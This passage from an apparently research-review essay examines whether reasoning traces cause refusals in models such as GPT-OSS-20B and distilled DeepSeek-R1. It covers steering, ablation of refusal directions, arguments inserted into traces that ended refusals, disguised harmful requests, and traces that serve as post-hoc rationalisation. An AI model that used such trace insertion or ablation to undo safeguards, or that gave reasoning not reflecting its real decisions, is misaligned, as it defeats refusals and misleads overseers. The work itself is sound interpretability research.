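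Yang and colleagues tested only one distilled model, and they steered it along the direction instead of ablating the direction. The 39 points therefore measure what steering can do while the trace stays fixed, and the unmodified model may rely on the direction to a different degree. They also ran no random-direction control, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the activations in general.

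### How much the outcome varies between traces

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied the trace's influence on refusal without steering the model or inserting any text. A reasoning model writes a different trace each time it receives the same request, because it picks its words partly at random. If the trace has no influence on refusal, the outcome should not depend on which trace the model wrote.

This analysis used the scored answers to the 1,946 requests from the ablation study, with up to 25 answers per request (five for each of five reasoning traces). It added 500 more borderline requests because some models refused so many of the originals.

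Let $S_i$ be the list of all scores for request $i$, and $S_{ij}$ the scores of the answers that followed its trace $j$. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how widely the scores in a list vary. With $n$ requests and $k_i$ traces for request $i$, the researchers compared two averages:

$$V_{\text{request}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma(S_i), \qquad V_{\text{trace}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\sigma(S_{i1}) + \cdots + \sigma(S_{ik_i})}{k_i}$$

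The left-hand average measures how much the outcome varies when only the request is fixed, and the right-hand average measures how much it varies when the trace is fixed too. Suppose a request has two traces, and every answer after one scores 0 while every answer after the other scores 1. The standard deviation is 0 for each trace but 0.5 for the whole request, because all the variation in outcome comes from the trace.

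Fixing the trace reduced the variation in all four models:

| Model | Average score | Variation with the request fixed | Variation with the trace also fixed | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93 |

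This is causal evidence, even though the researchers only observed the models. Two runs on the same request are identical until the model's random choices produce different words, so any later difference in the activations comes from those words and from later random choices. The sampling works like a randomised experiment in which chance assigns a trace to each answer.

The size of the reduction is harder to interpret, because part of it comes from grouping the answers and would appear even if the trace had no influence. Suppose a model refuses 24 times out of 25 and complies once by chance, regardless of the trace. The standard deviation of all 25 scores is about 0.20. Within the groups of five answers, it is 0.4 for the group with the one compliant answer and 0 for the other four. The average is 0.08, a reduction of about 60 per cent. For requests on which the model complies half the time,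 grouping alone reduces the measure by only about 12 per cent. Shuffling the answers at random among the traces would show how much of each model's reduction comes from grouping.

GPT-OSS-20B's reduction of 93 per cent is too large for this explanation. The average reductions of 38 to 49 per cent in the other models are small enough to fit it, but some individual requests are much more conclusive. In both the distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B, Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 requests whose scores varied widely overall (a standard deviation of at least 0.43) but hardly at all within a trace (an average standard deviation of at most 0.03). If the trace had no influence and each of the 25 answers either complied or refused, the chance of a request showing this pattern would be less than one in a million.

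One such request asked GPT-OSS-20B for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be illegal. The researchers sampled ten answers from each of five traces. The model complied nearly every time after two of the traces and refused every time after the other three. The published examples for GPT-OSS-20B are all borderline requests like this one. Those for the distilled Llama model include a plainly criminal request for help with identity theft. That model refused every time after three traces and answered every time after two.

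The method can't detect the trace's influence when every trace leads to the same outcome. A model might work out its refusal in the trace and reach the same conclusion each time, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, or it might refuse regardless of what it writes there. For many requests, every trace did lead to the same outcome, especially with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The experiment therefore shows that the trace decides some outcomes near the boundary between refusing and complying, but not whether it matters for clearly harmful requests.

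### Reversing GPT-OSS-20B's decisions

To test a request on which the model always makes the same decision, researchers have to supply reasoning it would not normally write. Reblitz-Richardson did this by inserting an argument into the reasoning trace of GPT-OSS-20B, the model trained by deliberative alignment, before it answered.

An argument that the request was harmful made the model refuse all seven benign requests. Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments of varying strength for complying with ten harmful requests that the model had firmly refused. As reported earlier, the strongest ended six of the ten refusals, and five when the test was repeated on the same requests.

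The true rates are very uncertain because there were so few requests. The 95 per cent interval for the seven benign requests runs from 65 to 100 per cent, and the same method gives roughly 31 to 83 per cent for six of the ten harmful requests. We also can't conclude that the model is easier to argue into refusing than out of it, because its initial decisions were less firm on the benign requests than on the harmful ones, where they were as firm as the measure allowed.

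Still, these reversals cover the firm refusals that the variance experiment could not. On the benign requests, a refusing trace was enough to produce a refusal. On about half of the harmful ones, the model refused only when the trace did not argue for complying. Neither result would occur if GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning were always a by-product. On the harmful requests that it kept refusing, the reasoning could be a by-product, or the refusal could have several causes, each sufficient on its own.

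Stronger arguments ended more refusals, which suggests that the inserted text had its effect through its content and not just by disrupting the model. But an argument can also give the model new information, such as who the user is and what the answer is for, and the model may follow that information without reconsidering anything. A better test of deliberation would keep the facts the same and change only the reasoning about them, for instance by replacing a correct application of a rule with an incorrect one.

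Reblitz-Richardson also checked whether the arguments acted through the refusal direction. As the arguments became stronger, the model's activations moved along that direction towards compliance, both at the end of the inserted text and at the start of the answer. But about one in five of 500 random directions, chosen to match the ordinary spread of the activations, showed at least as large a shift. Reblitz-Richardson therefore relies only on the changed answers, and does not count the movement as evidence for a joint mechanism, in which the trace lowers the internal refusal signal and the model then complies.

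In GPT-OSS-20B, Yamaguchi and colleagues ended most refusals by removing a direction, and changing the trace reversed some firm refusals. Together, these results narrow down the possible structures. They fit a chain or a joint cause, and they also fit a bypass if the model needs the removed direction to act on a written decision to decline. Yang and colleagues kept the original trace while steering, but neither study of GPT-OSS-20B kept it while removing the direction, so the direct effect in this model is unknown.

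### Whether the model trusts its own reasoning

*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (ICML, 2026) examines refusal in GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI introduced alongside the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The researchers steered the larger model's activations and inserted reasoning into its traces, and they identified three separable directions.

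One direction captures how harmful the request seems before the model has deliberated. Steering along it changed the model's behaviour smoothly, though strong steering damaged its abilities. Another, a standard refusal direction, separated refused from answered requests better than the other two, but steering along it was unreliable and made the model deliberate endlessly. Similarly, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 40 per cent of its outputs after Yamaguchi and colleagues removed its prompt direction.

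The remaining direction, called the *mismatch* vector in the study, tracks how well the reasoning trace fits the request. Steering along it changed how much the model relied on its own reasoning, producing abrupt compliance in one direction and self-doubt and repetitive loops in the other.

The model still refused some harmful requests when the researchers applied only mismatch steering or only inserted a harmless trace, but it complied when they combined the two. For these requests, testing either change alone would show no effect, as in the drug and protein example. The researchers conclude that refusal in this model depends on an intuitive sense of harm, explicit reasoning, and a mechanism that determines whether the reasoning can override the intuition.

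A simple formula shows how such a mechanism could work. Let $h$ be the strength of the intuitive harm signal, $c$ the strength of the trace's case for refusing, and $g$ the model's trust in the trace, all between 0 and 1. Suppose the model refuses when

$$(1 - g)\,h + g\,c > 0.5$$

For a harmful request ($h = 1$), a trace that argues for refusing ($c = 1$) and low trust ($g = 0.2$), the left side is 1 and the model refuses. Replacing the trace with a harmless one ($c = 0$) lowers the left side only to 0.8. Raising trust to 0.8 while keeping the original trace leaves it at 1, because the trace and the intuition agree. Making both changes lowers it to 0.2, and the model complies. The formula is only a sketch, and it does not explain why mismatch steering could produce compliance by itself.

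Yang and colleagues' results don't settle whether the activations and the trace contribute independently. The direct and indirect effects almost added up to the total, which might suggest independence, but as many as 46 of the 100 refusals may have ended only when both the activations and the trace changed.

Inserting a harmless trace after a harmful request may itself trigger the mismatch signal that makes the model discount the trace, because the trace fits the request badly. If GPT-OSS-20B has a similar signal, it could explain why the model still refused some requests despite Reblitz-Richardson's arguments, and those refusals might depend on the model's own reasoning more than the test indicates. Measuring the signal in ordinary runs, where the model writes the whole trace itself, would show whether it contributes to normal refusals.

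## Whether the outcome is settled before the reasoning begins

An argument placed in GPT-OSS-20B's trace reversed some of the model's firmest decisions, so the text there can change the outcome. In an ordinary run, though, the model writes the trace itself, and it has processed the whole request before it writes the first word. Ri and colleagues concluded that the outcome is largely settled by then, and that the trace mostly serves as post-hoc rationalisation, giving reasons for a decision already made.

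### Predicting the outcome from the first token

The researchers studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They gave each model 2,500 harmful requests, most of them disguised to get past safeguards, and 6,750 harmless ones, many of which look harmful. Four classifier models judged every final answer, and an answer counted as a refusal if at least three of them labeled it one.

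For each request, the researchers recorded the last layer's activation at the first token of the trace. They trained a probe to predict from this activation whether the model would eventually refuse, and tested it on requests not used in training.

They measured the probe's success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refused request higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Suppose a probe gives two refused requests scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two answered requests scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The refused request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every refused request above every answered one gives 1.

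The probes scored 0.84 to 0.95 across the four models. The researchers tested harmful and harmless requests separately, so a probe could not do well just by telling the two kinds apart. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on refusals and on compliant answers, ranged from 76 to 88 per cent, so even the best probe got about one case in eight wrong.

Probes at earlier positions detected little signal until close to the end of the request, where it rose sharply. As a control, Ri and colleagues trained a probe on the identity of the trace's first token instead of its activation, and this probe did little better than chance. For Olmo, its AUROC on both kinds of request combined was exactly 0.500, which suggests that every Olmo trace began with the same token.

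### How much changes during the trace

The researchers then measured how far the outcome was still open at later points. They sampled eight traces for each request, cut each one after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of its length, and had the model write eight final answers from each cut. If a share $q$ of the eight answers are refusals, the *continuation variance* is

$$4q(1 - q)$$

This measure is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. A seven-to-one split gives 0.44, and fair coin tosses would average 0.875. With the trace cut at 20 per cent, all four models averaged below 0.2, and the averages fell further at later cuts. Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking rarely changes the direction set by a short opening.

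The measure supports a weaker conclusion. Cutting the trace makes the model answer at once, so a low variance means that eight immediate answers agree with one another. They could all differ from the answer the model would have given after finishing its reasoning. If all eight answers are refusals at 20 per cent of the trace and all eight are compliant at 100 per cent, the variance is 0 both times, even though the rest of the trace reversed the outcome. Some shifts of this kind occurred when the researchers kept more of each trace, with most models complying more often and GPT-OSS-20B refusing more often.

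The outcome could also still be open in many cases when the average is below 0.2. If a fifth of the shortened traces left both outcomes equally likely and the rest settled the outcome completely, the average would be 0.175. And 20 per cent of a trace already includes some reasoning, which may be what settled the outcome.

In another experiment, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each request with thinking on and 32 with it off, and labelled the request in each mode by what the model did in most answers. Depending on the model and the type of request, 70 to 97 per cent of requests kept their label. Where the label changed, thinking tended to make Qwen, Olmo and Phi comply more with both harmful and harmless requests and GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both, so it did not consistently improve the models' decisions.

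This is a good reason to doubt that thinking improves safety. But even when thinking changes a decision to refuse for the worse, the decision still depends on the thinking, and decisions changed for up to 30 per cent of requests. Overall refusal rates can hide these changes, because refusals gained can cancel out refusals lost. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared the two modes in four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and found that the rate of what it calls in-voice non-compliance differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Thinking had a clearer effect on the form of refusals in Qwen3-32B, where bare refusals fell from 18.3 to 8.9 per cent and ethical justifications became more common.

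Switching thinking off may also do more than remove the trace. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak. Without thinking, it interrupted at 99 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23 per cent with thinking. Given a difference this large, the model may be following a different policy when thinking is off, so a changed label need not be due to anything in the trace.

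### Changes of mind that change nothing

The most direct evidence of deliberation that is only for show comes from points where a trace seems to change direction. Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 500 requests and had three large language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Depending on the model, 15 to 34 per cent of the traces changed stance at least once.

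For each change, the researchers cut the trace just before it and just after it, and sampled 100 final answers from each cut. With refusal rates $q_{\text{before}}$ and $q_{\text{after}}$, the effect of the change is

$$\Delta = s\,(q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}})$$

where $s$ is 1 if the text turned towards refusal and −1 if it turned towards compliance. If the model refuses 40 times out of 100 before it raises a safety concern and 70 times afterwards, $\Delta$ is 0.3. A positive value means that the answers moved the way the text did.

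Between 71 and 92 per cent of the changes had no statistically significant effect. About 74 per cent came when the outcome was already *locked*, meaning that at least 95 per cent of the answers sampled before the change agreed. Dividing the number of effective changes per trace by the total number shows a large difference between models:

| Model | Changes of stance per trace | Changes with a significant effect, per trace | Share with an effect (%) |
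|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28 |

GPT-OSS-20B, the model with deliberative alignment, wavers least in its text. Its wavering is the most likely to affect its answer, but it wavers so rarely that it still has the fewest effective changes per trace. Across the models, 87 to 98 per cent of the significant changes moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so in these cases the models seem to have followed what they wrote.

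When a trace changes stance, the outcome is usually already settled. It is harder to say whether the whole trace is rationalisation. If the outcome is settled halfway through, the earlier sentences may have settled it. Most traces also contain no change of stance, and a trace that argues steadily for refusal could still cause the refusal.

### Whether safety training adds deliberation

Ri and colleagues repeated these measurements with nine methods for making reasoning models safer. Three insert reminders or self-checks while the model is thinking, and six retrain it. No method reduced both compliance with harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones in any of the four models. ThinkSafe reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9 to 30.9 per cent but raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0 to 44.6 per cent. STAR-1 had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B, raising compliance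 with harmful requests from 26.5 to 71.7 per cent and reducing refusals of harmless ones from 44.9 to 14.8 per cent.

The methods did not consistently increase effective deliberation either. Inserting reminders usually reduced changes of stance, by as much as 95 per cent in Phi-4-Reasoning. Retraining models on their own traces reduced both effective and ineffective changes and left the early signal as readable as before. Retraining on traces from other sources weakened the early signal, lowering the AUROC by 0.11, but the number of effective changes stayed about the same.

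Counting effective changes of stance is a narrow way to measure deliberation, because training might teach a model to apply a rule correctly the first time. The count would then fall even though the reasoning had become more useful. The poor trade-off between the two kinds of error is more informative, because better judgement should reduce both.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They gave 1,000 harmful requests to four open models, including GPT-OSS-20B, and scored how harmful each reasoning trace and each answer was. Most traces stayed harmless. When a trace did become harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too, and the model rarely recovered. They call such reasoning a "rubber stamp" for a response the model has already settled on. The pattern is equally consistent with that description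 and with a chain in which the answer depends on the trace.

To address this, they trained a small model with one reward for exploring harmful lines of thought and another for a safe final answer. They report that it balances safety and unnecessary refusals better than other open models of its size. This is encouraging, although a model trained this way might learn to answer safely partly by disregarding its own reasoning.

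### Why an early signal need not be a decision

Suppose the tutoring model from the earlier example decides only by reasoning in its trace, and that it refuses to write finished essays for pupils but gives them hints when asked. A probe that detects requests for finished essays will predict the refusals almost perfectly before the trace begins, although the model has not yet decided. The same holds for any model whose outcome depends predictably on the request, wherever the decision takes place.

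A probe's AUROC is therefore most informative when compared with that of a predictor that sees only the text of the request. Ri and colleagues report a control that uses the first token of the trace, which is a much weaker comparison. Even knowing only which benchmark a request came from can help predict refusal. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58 per cent of the requests in one of their harmless benchmarks, 43 per cent in another and 3 per cent in a third, so the source alone would give an AUROC of about 0.67. That is well short of 0.84, but the wording of a request contains far more information than its source does.

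Mendi and Bent warn that information in the text can inflate a probe's results. After they controlled for this in their conversation task, Qwen3-8B's decision became readable only during the trace. In a version trained to answer directly, the decision was readable at the end of the prompt. Qwen3-8B is also one of the four models in the refusal study, but developers do not train it to stay out of conversations the way they train it to refuse, so its refusals may still form earlier.

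Reasoning can also change an answer that a probe could predict before the reasoning began. In one task, Cox and colleagues asked five chat models to spot anachronisms in statements about history. Their probes predicted the answers before the reasoning with an AUROC of at least 0.988 for every model. But when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model changed its answer more than half the time. Replacing it with an ellipsis usually had little effect. The models evidently didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers, but it could still change them. A refusal could likewise be predictable from the first token and still be changed by the reasoning that follows.

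Steering along the early signal is a better test of whether it influences the outcome. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call an external tool. A probe predicted the decision before the first reasoning token with an AUROC above 0.9. At the strongest reported setting, steering along the direction between the two outcomes flipped 11 to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and task, while steering along an unrelated direction flipped none.

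In one case the user asked for a song, but the only tool available set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it could not play music, while the steered model reasoned that the volume control was the right tool and set it to 100. Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret such traces as rationalisations of a decision that the steering imposed.

However, the researchers steered throughout the trace and the answer, so some of the effect may have passed through the reasoning, and one of their comparisons suggests that it did. On both tasks, the strongest steering flipped more of Qwen3-4B's decisions with thinking on than with it off. When they pushed the model towards using a tool on the main benchmark, for example, 62 per cent of decisions flipped with thinking on and 29 per cent with it off. If the trace were only a by-product, there would be no obvious reason for this difference, although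 thinking also makes the output longer, which gives the steering more tokens to act on.

The effect does not seem to be universal. Cox and colleagues could read the final answer early with some success in the one reasoning model they tested, but they could rarely change it by steering. Ri and colleagues did not steer along the early signal in their refusal study. Researchers could test that signal directly by altering the activations only at the end of the request, then letting the model reason and answer without further interference. If the outcome changed, swapping reasoning traces between the altered and unaltered models would show how much of the effect came indirectly, through the reasoning.

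### Easy questions and hard ones

A model that immediately recognises an obviously harmful request does not need to deliberate, and Ri and colleagues accept that an early signal is not a fault in such cases. Research on factual questions suggests that difficulty makes a large difference. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one that mostly requires recall and one that requires graduate-level scientific reasoning.

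They predicted the model's final answer at successive points in each trace, using three methods. The first applied a probe to the activations up to that point, the second made the model answer immediately, and the third used a separate language model to look for a conclusion in the text so far. If the first two methods succeed long before the third, the model's answer is available internally well before the written reasoning reaches a conclusion.

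On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, and the text-based predictor caught up later. On the hard questions, all three began near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe and the text-based predictor improved over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on hard ones. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

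Two of DeepSeek-R1's traces illustrate the difference. When asked about a term from history, the model wrote that it needed to recall the meaning and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one answer stayed above 90 per cent. When asked about a line of Python code, it first chose the answer for an old version of the language. It then identified the version in the question as a newer one, and the text and the probe's prediction changed together.

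Boppana and colleagues also counted moments when DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation on the recall questions. These were about twice as common per step in ordinary traces (0.045) as in traces where the probe was confident throughout (0.020). They take this as a sign that such moments reflect genuine uncertainty. But the rate in the confident traces was still nearly half the ordinary rate, so many apparent changes of mind occurred when the answer was never in doubt, which makes this finding closer to the refusal results than it first seems.

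If refusals behave like these questions, the outcome should be readable early for requests the model finds clear and form later for those it finds doubtful. Easy cases could still explain the refusal study's results, even though its benchmarks were meant to be hard, because a model may have no doubt about a request that is hard to judge correctly. Qwen3-8B complied with 87 per cent of the harmful requests and refused only 6 per cent of the harmless ones, so it may have taken most of the disguised requests at face value. Sorting requests by how consistently each model refuses them, and testing the probe on each group, would match the comparison in *Reasoning Theater* more closely.

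The same work offers an explanation for another refusal finding. Ri and colleagues measured the distance between the average activations of traces that ended in refusal and those that ended in compliance, relative to the spread within each group. The two groups were far apart at the first token, close together through the middle, and far apart again at the end. This "refusal valley" appeared in all nine models they examined, and it might suggest that the outcome becomes less settled during reasoning.

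A simpler explanation is that traces tend to begin and end with the same tokens, but halfway through, the comparison is between unrelated words. Boppana and colleagues found that probes on single tokens did little better than chance at tracking the answer through a trace, but a probe that combined information from many tokens succeeded. The refusal signal may also persist through the middle of the trace in a form that comparing single tokens misses.

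### Outcomes that form sentence by sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled reasoning traces one sentence at a time to find where the outcome forms. They gave the model the request alone, then the request with the first sentence of a trace, then with the first two, and so on. From each starting point, the model finished the reasoning and gave a final answer ten times, and the researchers measured how much the compliance scores varied. A sudden drop in variation marks a sentence that settles the outcome.

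They did this with 32 requests each for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. In the distilled model, the variation fell steeply near the beginning of the trace, often after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it fell gradually over the whole trace.

To isolate the effect of the opening sentence, the researchers took five openings that the distilled model had written for a single criminal request and sampled 15 completions from each. All five restated the request with slightly different framing, but their average compliance scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.98. The same openings produced broadly similar results in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was also distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both models may have inherited the association between certain openings and refusal from DeepSeek-R1, though nobody has tested DeepSeek-R1 itself. The first sentence did not always determine the outcome.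 For another request, completions from one opening varied widely in compliance, with an average score of 0.48.

In these cases the refusal depends on the trace but not on deliberation, because a chance difference in the opening words determines what follows before the model has weighed anything. Replacing the trace would change the outcome, so by that test the refusal would rely on the written text. To show that it relied on reasons, researchers would also have to find that the later sentences, where the reasons appear, affected the outcome.

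The result for the distilled model fits well with the finding that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the trace. The result for GPT-OSS-20B seems to conflict with that finding, but the two studies used different requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues took theirs from the unusual requests in their variance experiment whose outcome depended almost entirely on which trace the model wrote. Ri and colleagues averaged over hard requests of every kind, so a small group of requests whose outcome took longer to settle would barely have affected their figures.

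The researchers picked requests with high variation at the start and almost none at the end, so variation was certain to decline, and only the shape of the decline is informative. The requests given to GPT-OSS-20B also seem to have been more borderline than those given to the distilled model, so GPT-OSS-20B's slower decline could be due to the requests, its larger size or its training.

The other difference is that Yamaguchi and colleagues let the models continue reasoning after the cut, while Ri and colleagues made them answer immediately. GPT-OSS-20B might give eight matching answers when stopped after a fifth of its trace, and still reach different conclusions if allowed to finish. Running both procedures on the same requests would show how much of the disagreement comes from this difference.

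The outcome cannot have been settled before the reasoning began, at least for the requests that Yamaguchi and colleagues chose. Rationalisation is also a poor general description of the distilled Llama model's traces, since Yang and colleagues ended almost half of the refusals they tested in that model by replacing only the trace.

### A refusal signal that disappears at the end

Some reasoning models keep an internal signal associated with refusal until just before they answer, then comply. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from normal replies to ordinary ones, and applied it to every token from the request to the end of the reasoning trace. In several models with weak safety training, including distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probe's refusal score for harmful requests rose during the trace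 and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which close the reasoning and are the same in every trace. Safer models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop.

*Reasoning Theater* describes models whose answers are available early and stay the same as the text continues. Here, the early signal points to refusal, but the model complies. An internal state that resembles refusal for most of a trace therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse.

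It is less certain what disappears at the "refusal cliff". The probe learned from harmful requests that the model refused and ordinary requests that it answered, so it could be tracking harmfulness, refusal or both. If it mainly tracks harmfulness, the high score means that the model still recognises the request as harmful, and the model may never have been about to refuse, although the name "refusal cliff" assumes that it was. That possibility also explains how the result can be consistent with the early predictions of Ri and colleagues. Their probe learned to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from harmful requests that it answered, so it could give a low refusal score to a request that the model recognises as harmful but is likely to answer.

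Causal evidence shows that something suppresses refusal at the end. Yin and colleagues identified attention heads that lowered the probe's score at the closing tokens. Disabling about 3 per cent of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10 per cent. The score is evidently connected to the model's behaviour, even if it is not a pure measure of the intention to refuse.

The researchers also made two of the distilled models stop reasoning early and answer. The drop became smaller and the models refused more often, much as three of the four models in the study by Ri and colleagues refused more with thinking switched off. The reasoning therefore seems to have made compliance more likely in these models, which it would not have done if it had merely justified a decision already made.

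## Why a refusal can survive the removal of a mechanism it uses

At the refusal cliff, an internal signal associated with refusal is present for most of the trace, yet the model complies. Ablation experiments can produce the reverse, where the model still refuses after researchers remove a signal. The refusal may still have depended on that signal before the ablation, even if the researchers found the right direction and removed all of it.

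### Two routes to one refusal

Imagine a model with two routes to refusal. Route A responds to harmful content in a request, and route B responds to a rule that the model has recalled. Let $A$ be 1 when route A is active and 0 when it is silent, and define $B$ in the same way. The model refuses if either route is active:

$$R = \max(A, B)$$

If a request activates both routes, removing route A leaves $R = \max(0, 1) = 1$ and removing route B leaves $R = \max(1, 0) = 1$, so the model still refuses. It answers only when both are removed, so a researcher who removes one route at a time will find that neither seems to matter.

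Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard example of it to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Under the but-for test used in law, something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither throw caused it to break.

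In a related case, *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's finds no bottle left to hit. Billy's throw was a backup that had no effect. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out that the but-for test fails here too, since changing any one candidate cause leaves the outcome as it was. The toy model becomes a case of preemption if route B is active only when route A is silent. The two versions respond identically to every simple removal:

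| Intervention | Both routes active | B active only when A is silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses | Refuses |
| Remove A | Refuses | Refuses |
| Remove B | Refuses | Refuses |
| Remove both | Answers | Answers |
| Remove A, hold B at its original value | Refuses | Answers |

Mueller wrote in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in language models but not yet simultaneous overdetermination. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one makes a measurable difference. However, some refusals in GPT-OSS-120B come close to overdetermination, since they ended only when researchers combined mismatch steering with a harmless trace.

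Counting refusals can also miss a route's contribution when several routes add to the same score. Suppose two routes each add 1.5 to a model's refusal score, and the model refuses whenever the total is at least 1. Removing one route lowers the score from 3 to 1.5, so the model still refuses.

### Holding the backup still

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of *actual causes*, the causes of one particular event, in *Causes and Explanations* (2013), first published in 2001. They apply the but-for test to an altered version of the situation, in which some other mechanism has broken down. If both routes are active in the toy model, switching off route B makes the refusal depend on route A, so A counts as a cause. B counts as a cause for the same reason.

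Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows fewer alterations. We may hold other variables only at the values they actually had. Suppose $X$ had the value $x$ and the model refused. Then $X = x$ caused the refusal if there is an alternative value $x'$, and a set of other variables $W$ with actual values $w$, such that

$$R_{X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w} = 0$$

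The arrows mean that we set the variables to those values and let everything else change accordingly. $X$ can contain several variables, but no smaller part of it may satisfy the condition.

This handles preemption well. Route B was inactive in the actual run, so we hold it at 0. Removing route A then makes the refusal disappear, so only route A was a cause. When both routes are active, we hold B at its actual value of 1, and the refusal survives the removal of A. The cause is then A and B together, and each is only part of it. Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in this sense.

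Researchers can apply the same procedure to a network by recording the backup's activations in an ordinary run, then ablating the suspected mechanism while holding the backup at those values. But it is hard to know which components to hold. If the mechanism works by influencing a later component and the researchers hold that component too, they block the mechanism's own effect and get another false negative.

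In a harder case, an engineer at a junction sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Under Halpern's definition, the engineer's choice is not a cause of the arrival if we describe the case simply. It becomes a cause if the description has a separate variable for each track, because we can then hold the left track empty.

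Reasoning models could behave like this. The tutoring model from the earlier example might decline to write a pupil's essay because its trace cites the rule on graded work. With its safety mechanism disabled, it might decline because the essay is too long for one reply. The mechanism determined the reason for the refusal but not whether the model refused. The more detailed description seems right for asking whether the model refused because of the rule, so the test has to compare the reasons as well as the outcomes.

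### What later layers do after an ablation

Networks often compensate partly for an ablation. Researchers reported in 2022 that when they disabled attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to supply a name needed to complete a sentence, other heads began to contribute more.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave it prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a player was known for. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts, and measured how strongly each later layer promoted the original answer. In some cases, a later attention layer promoted the answer more strongly than it had before the replacement.

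Some later MLPs also responded to the ablation, by pushing down the leading answer's score less than they did in the intact model. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the score that the answer had lost. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training and had earlier been suggested as the reason models learn to compensate.

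Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed attention heads one at a time while models processed ordinary text. They compared the change in the next token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability, with the change in the head's own direct contribution:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models. It was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, though it sometimes exceeded the contribution that was lost.

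Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup. Models rescale the residual stream before computing the logits. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda attributed perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair to this.

They also found neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. Suppose one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response, for a net contribution of $0.3x$. If researchers remove the first component, the second has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. This looks like $0.7x$ of repair, although no other component has taken over the removed component's role.

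### Every ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that this kind of cancellation explains much of what looks like repair. It reports experiments on four chat models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which the paper calls the core, carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

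Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, with one of the pair true and the other false. Let $a$ be the core's activation on the statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner, and $m$ the midpoint between them. An ablation that sets the activation to $v$ then amounts to a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

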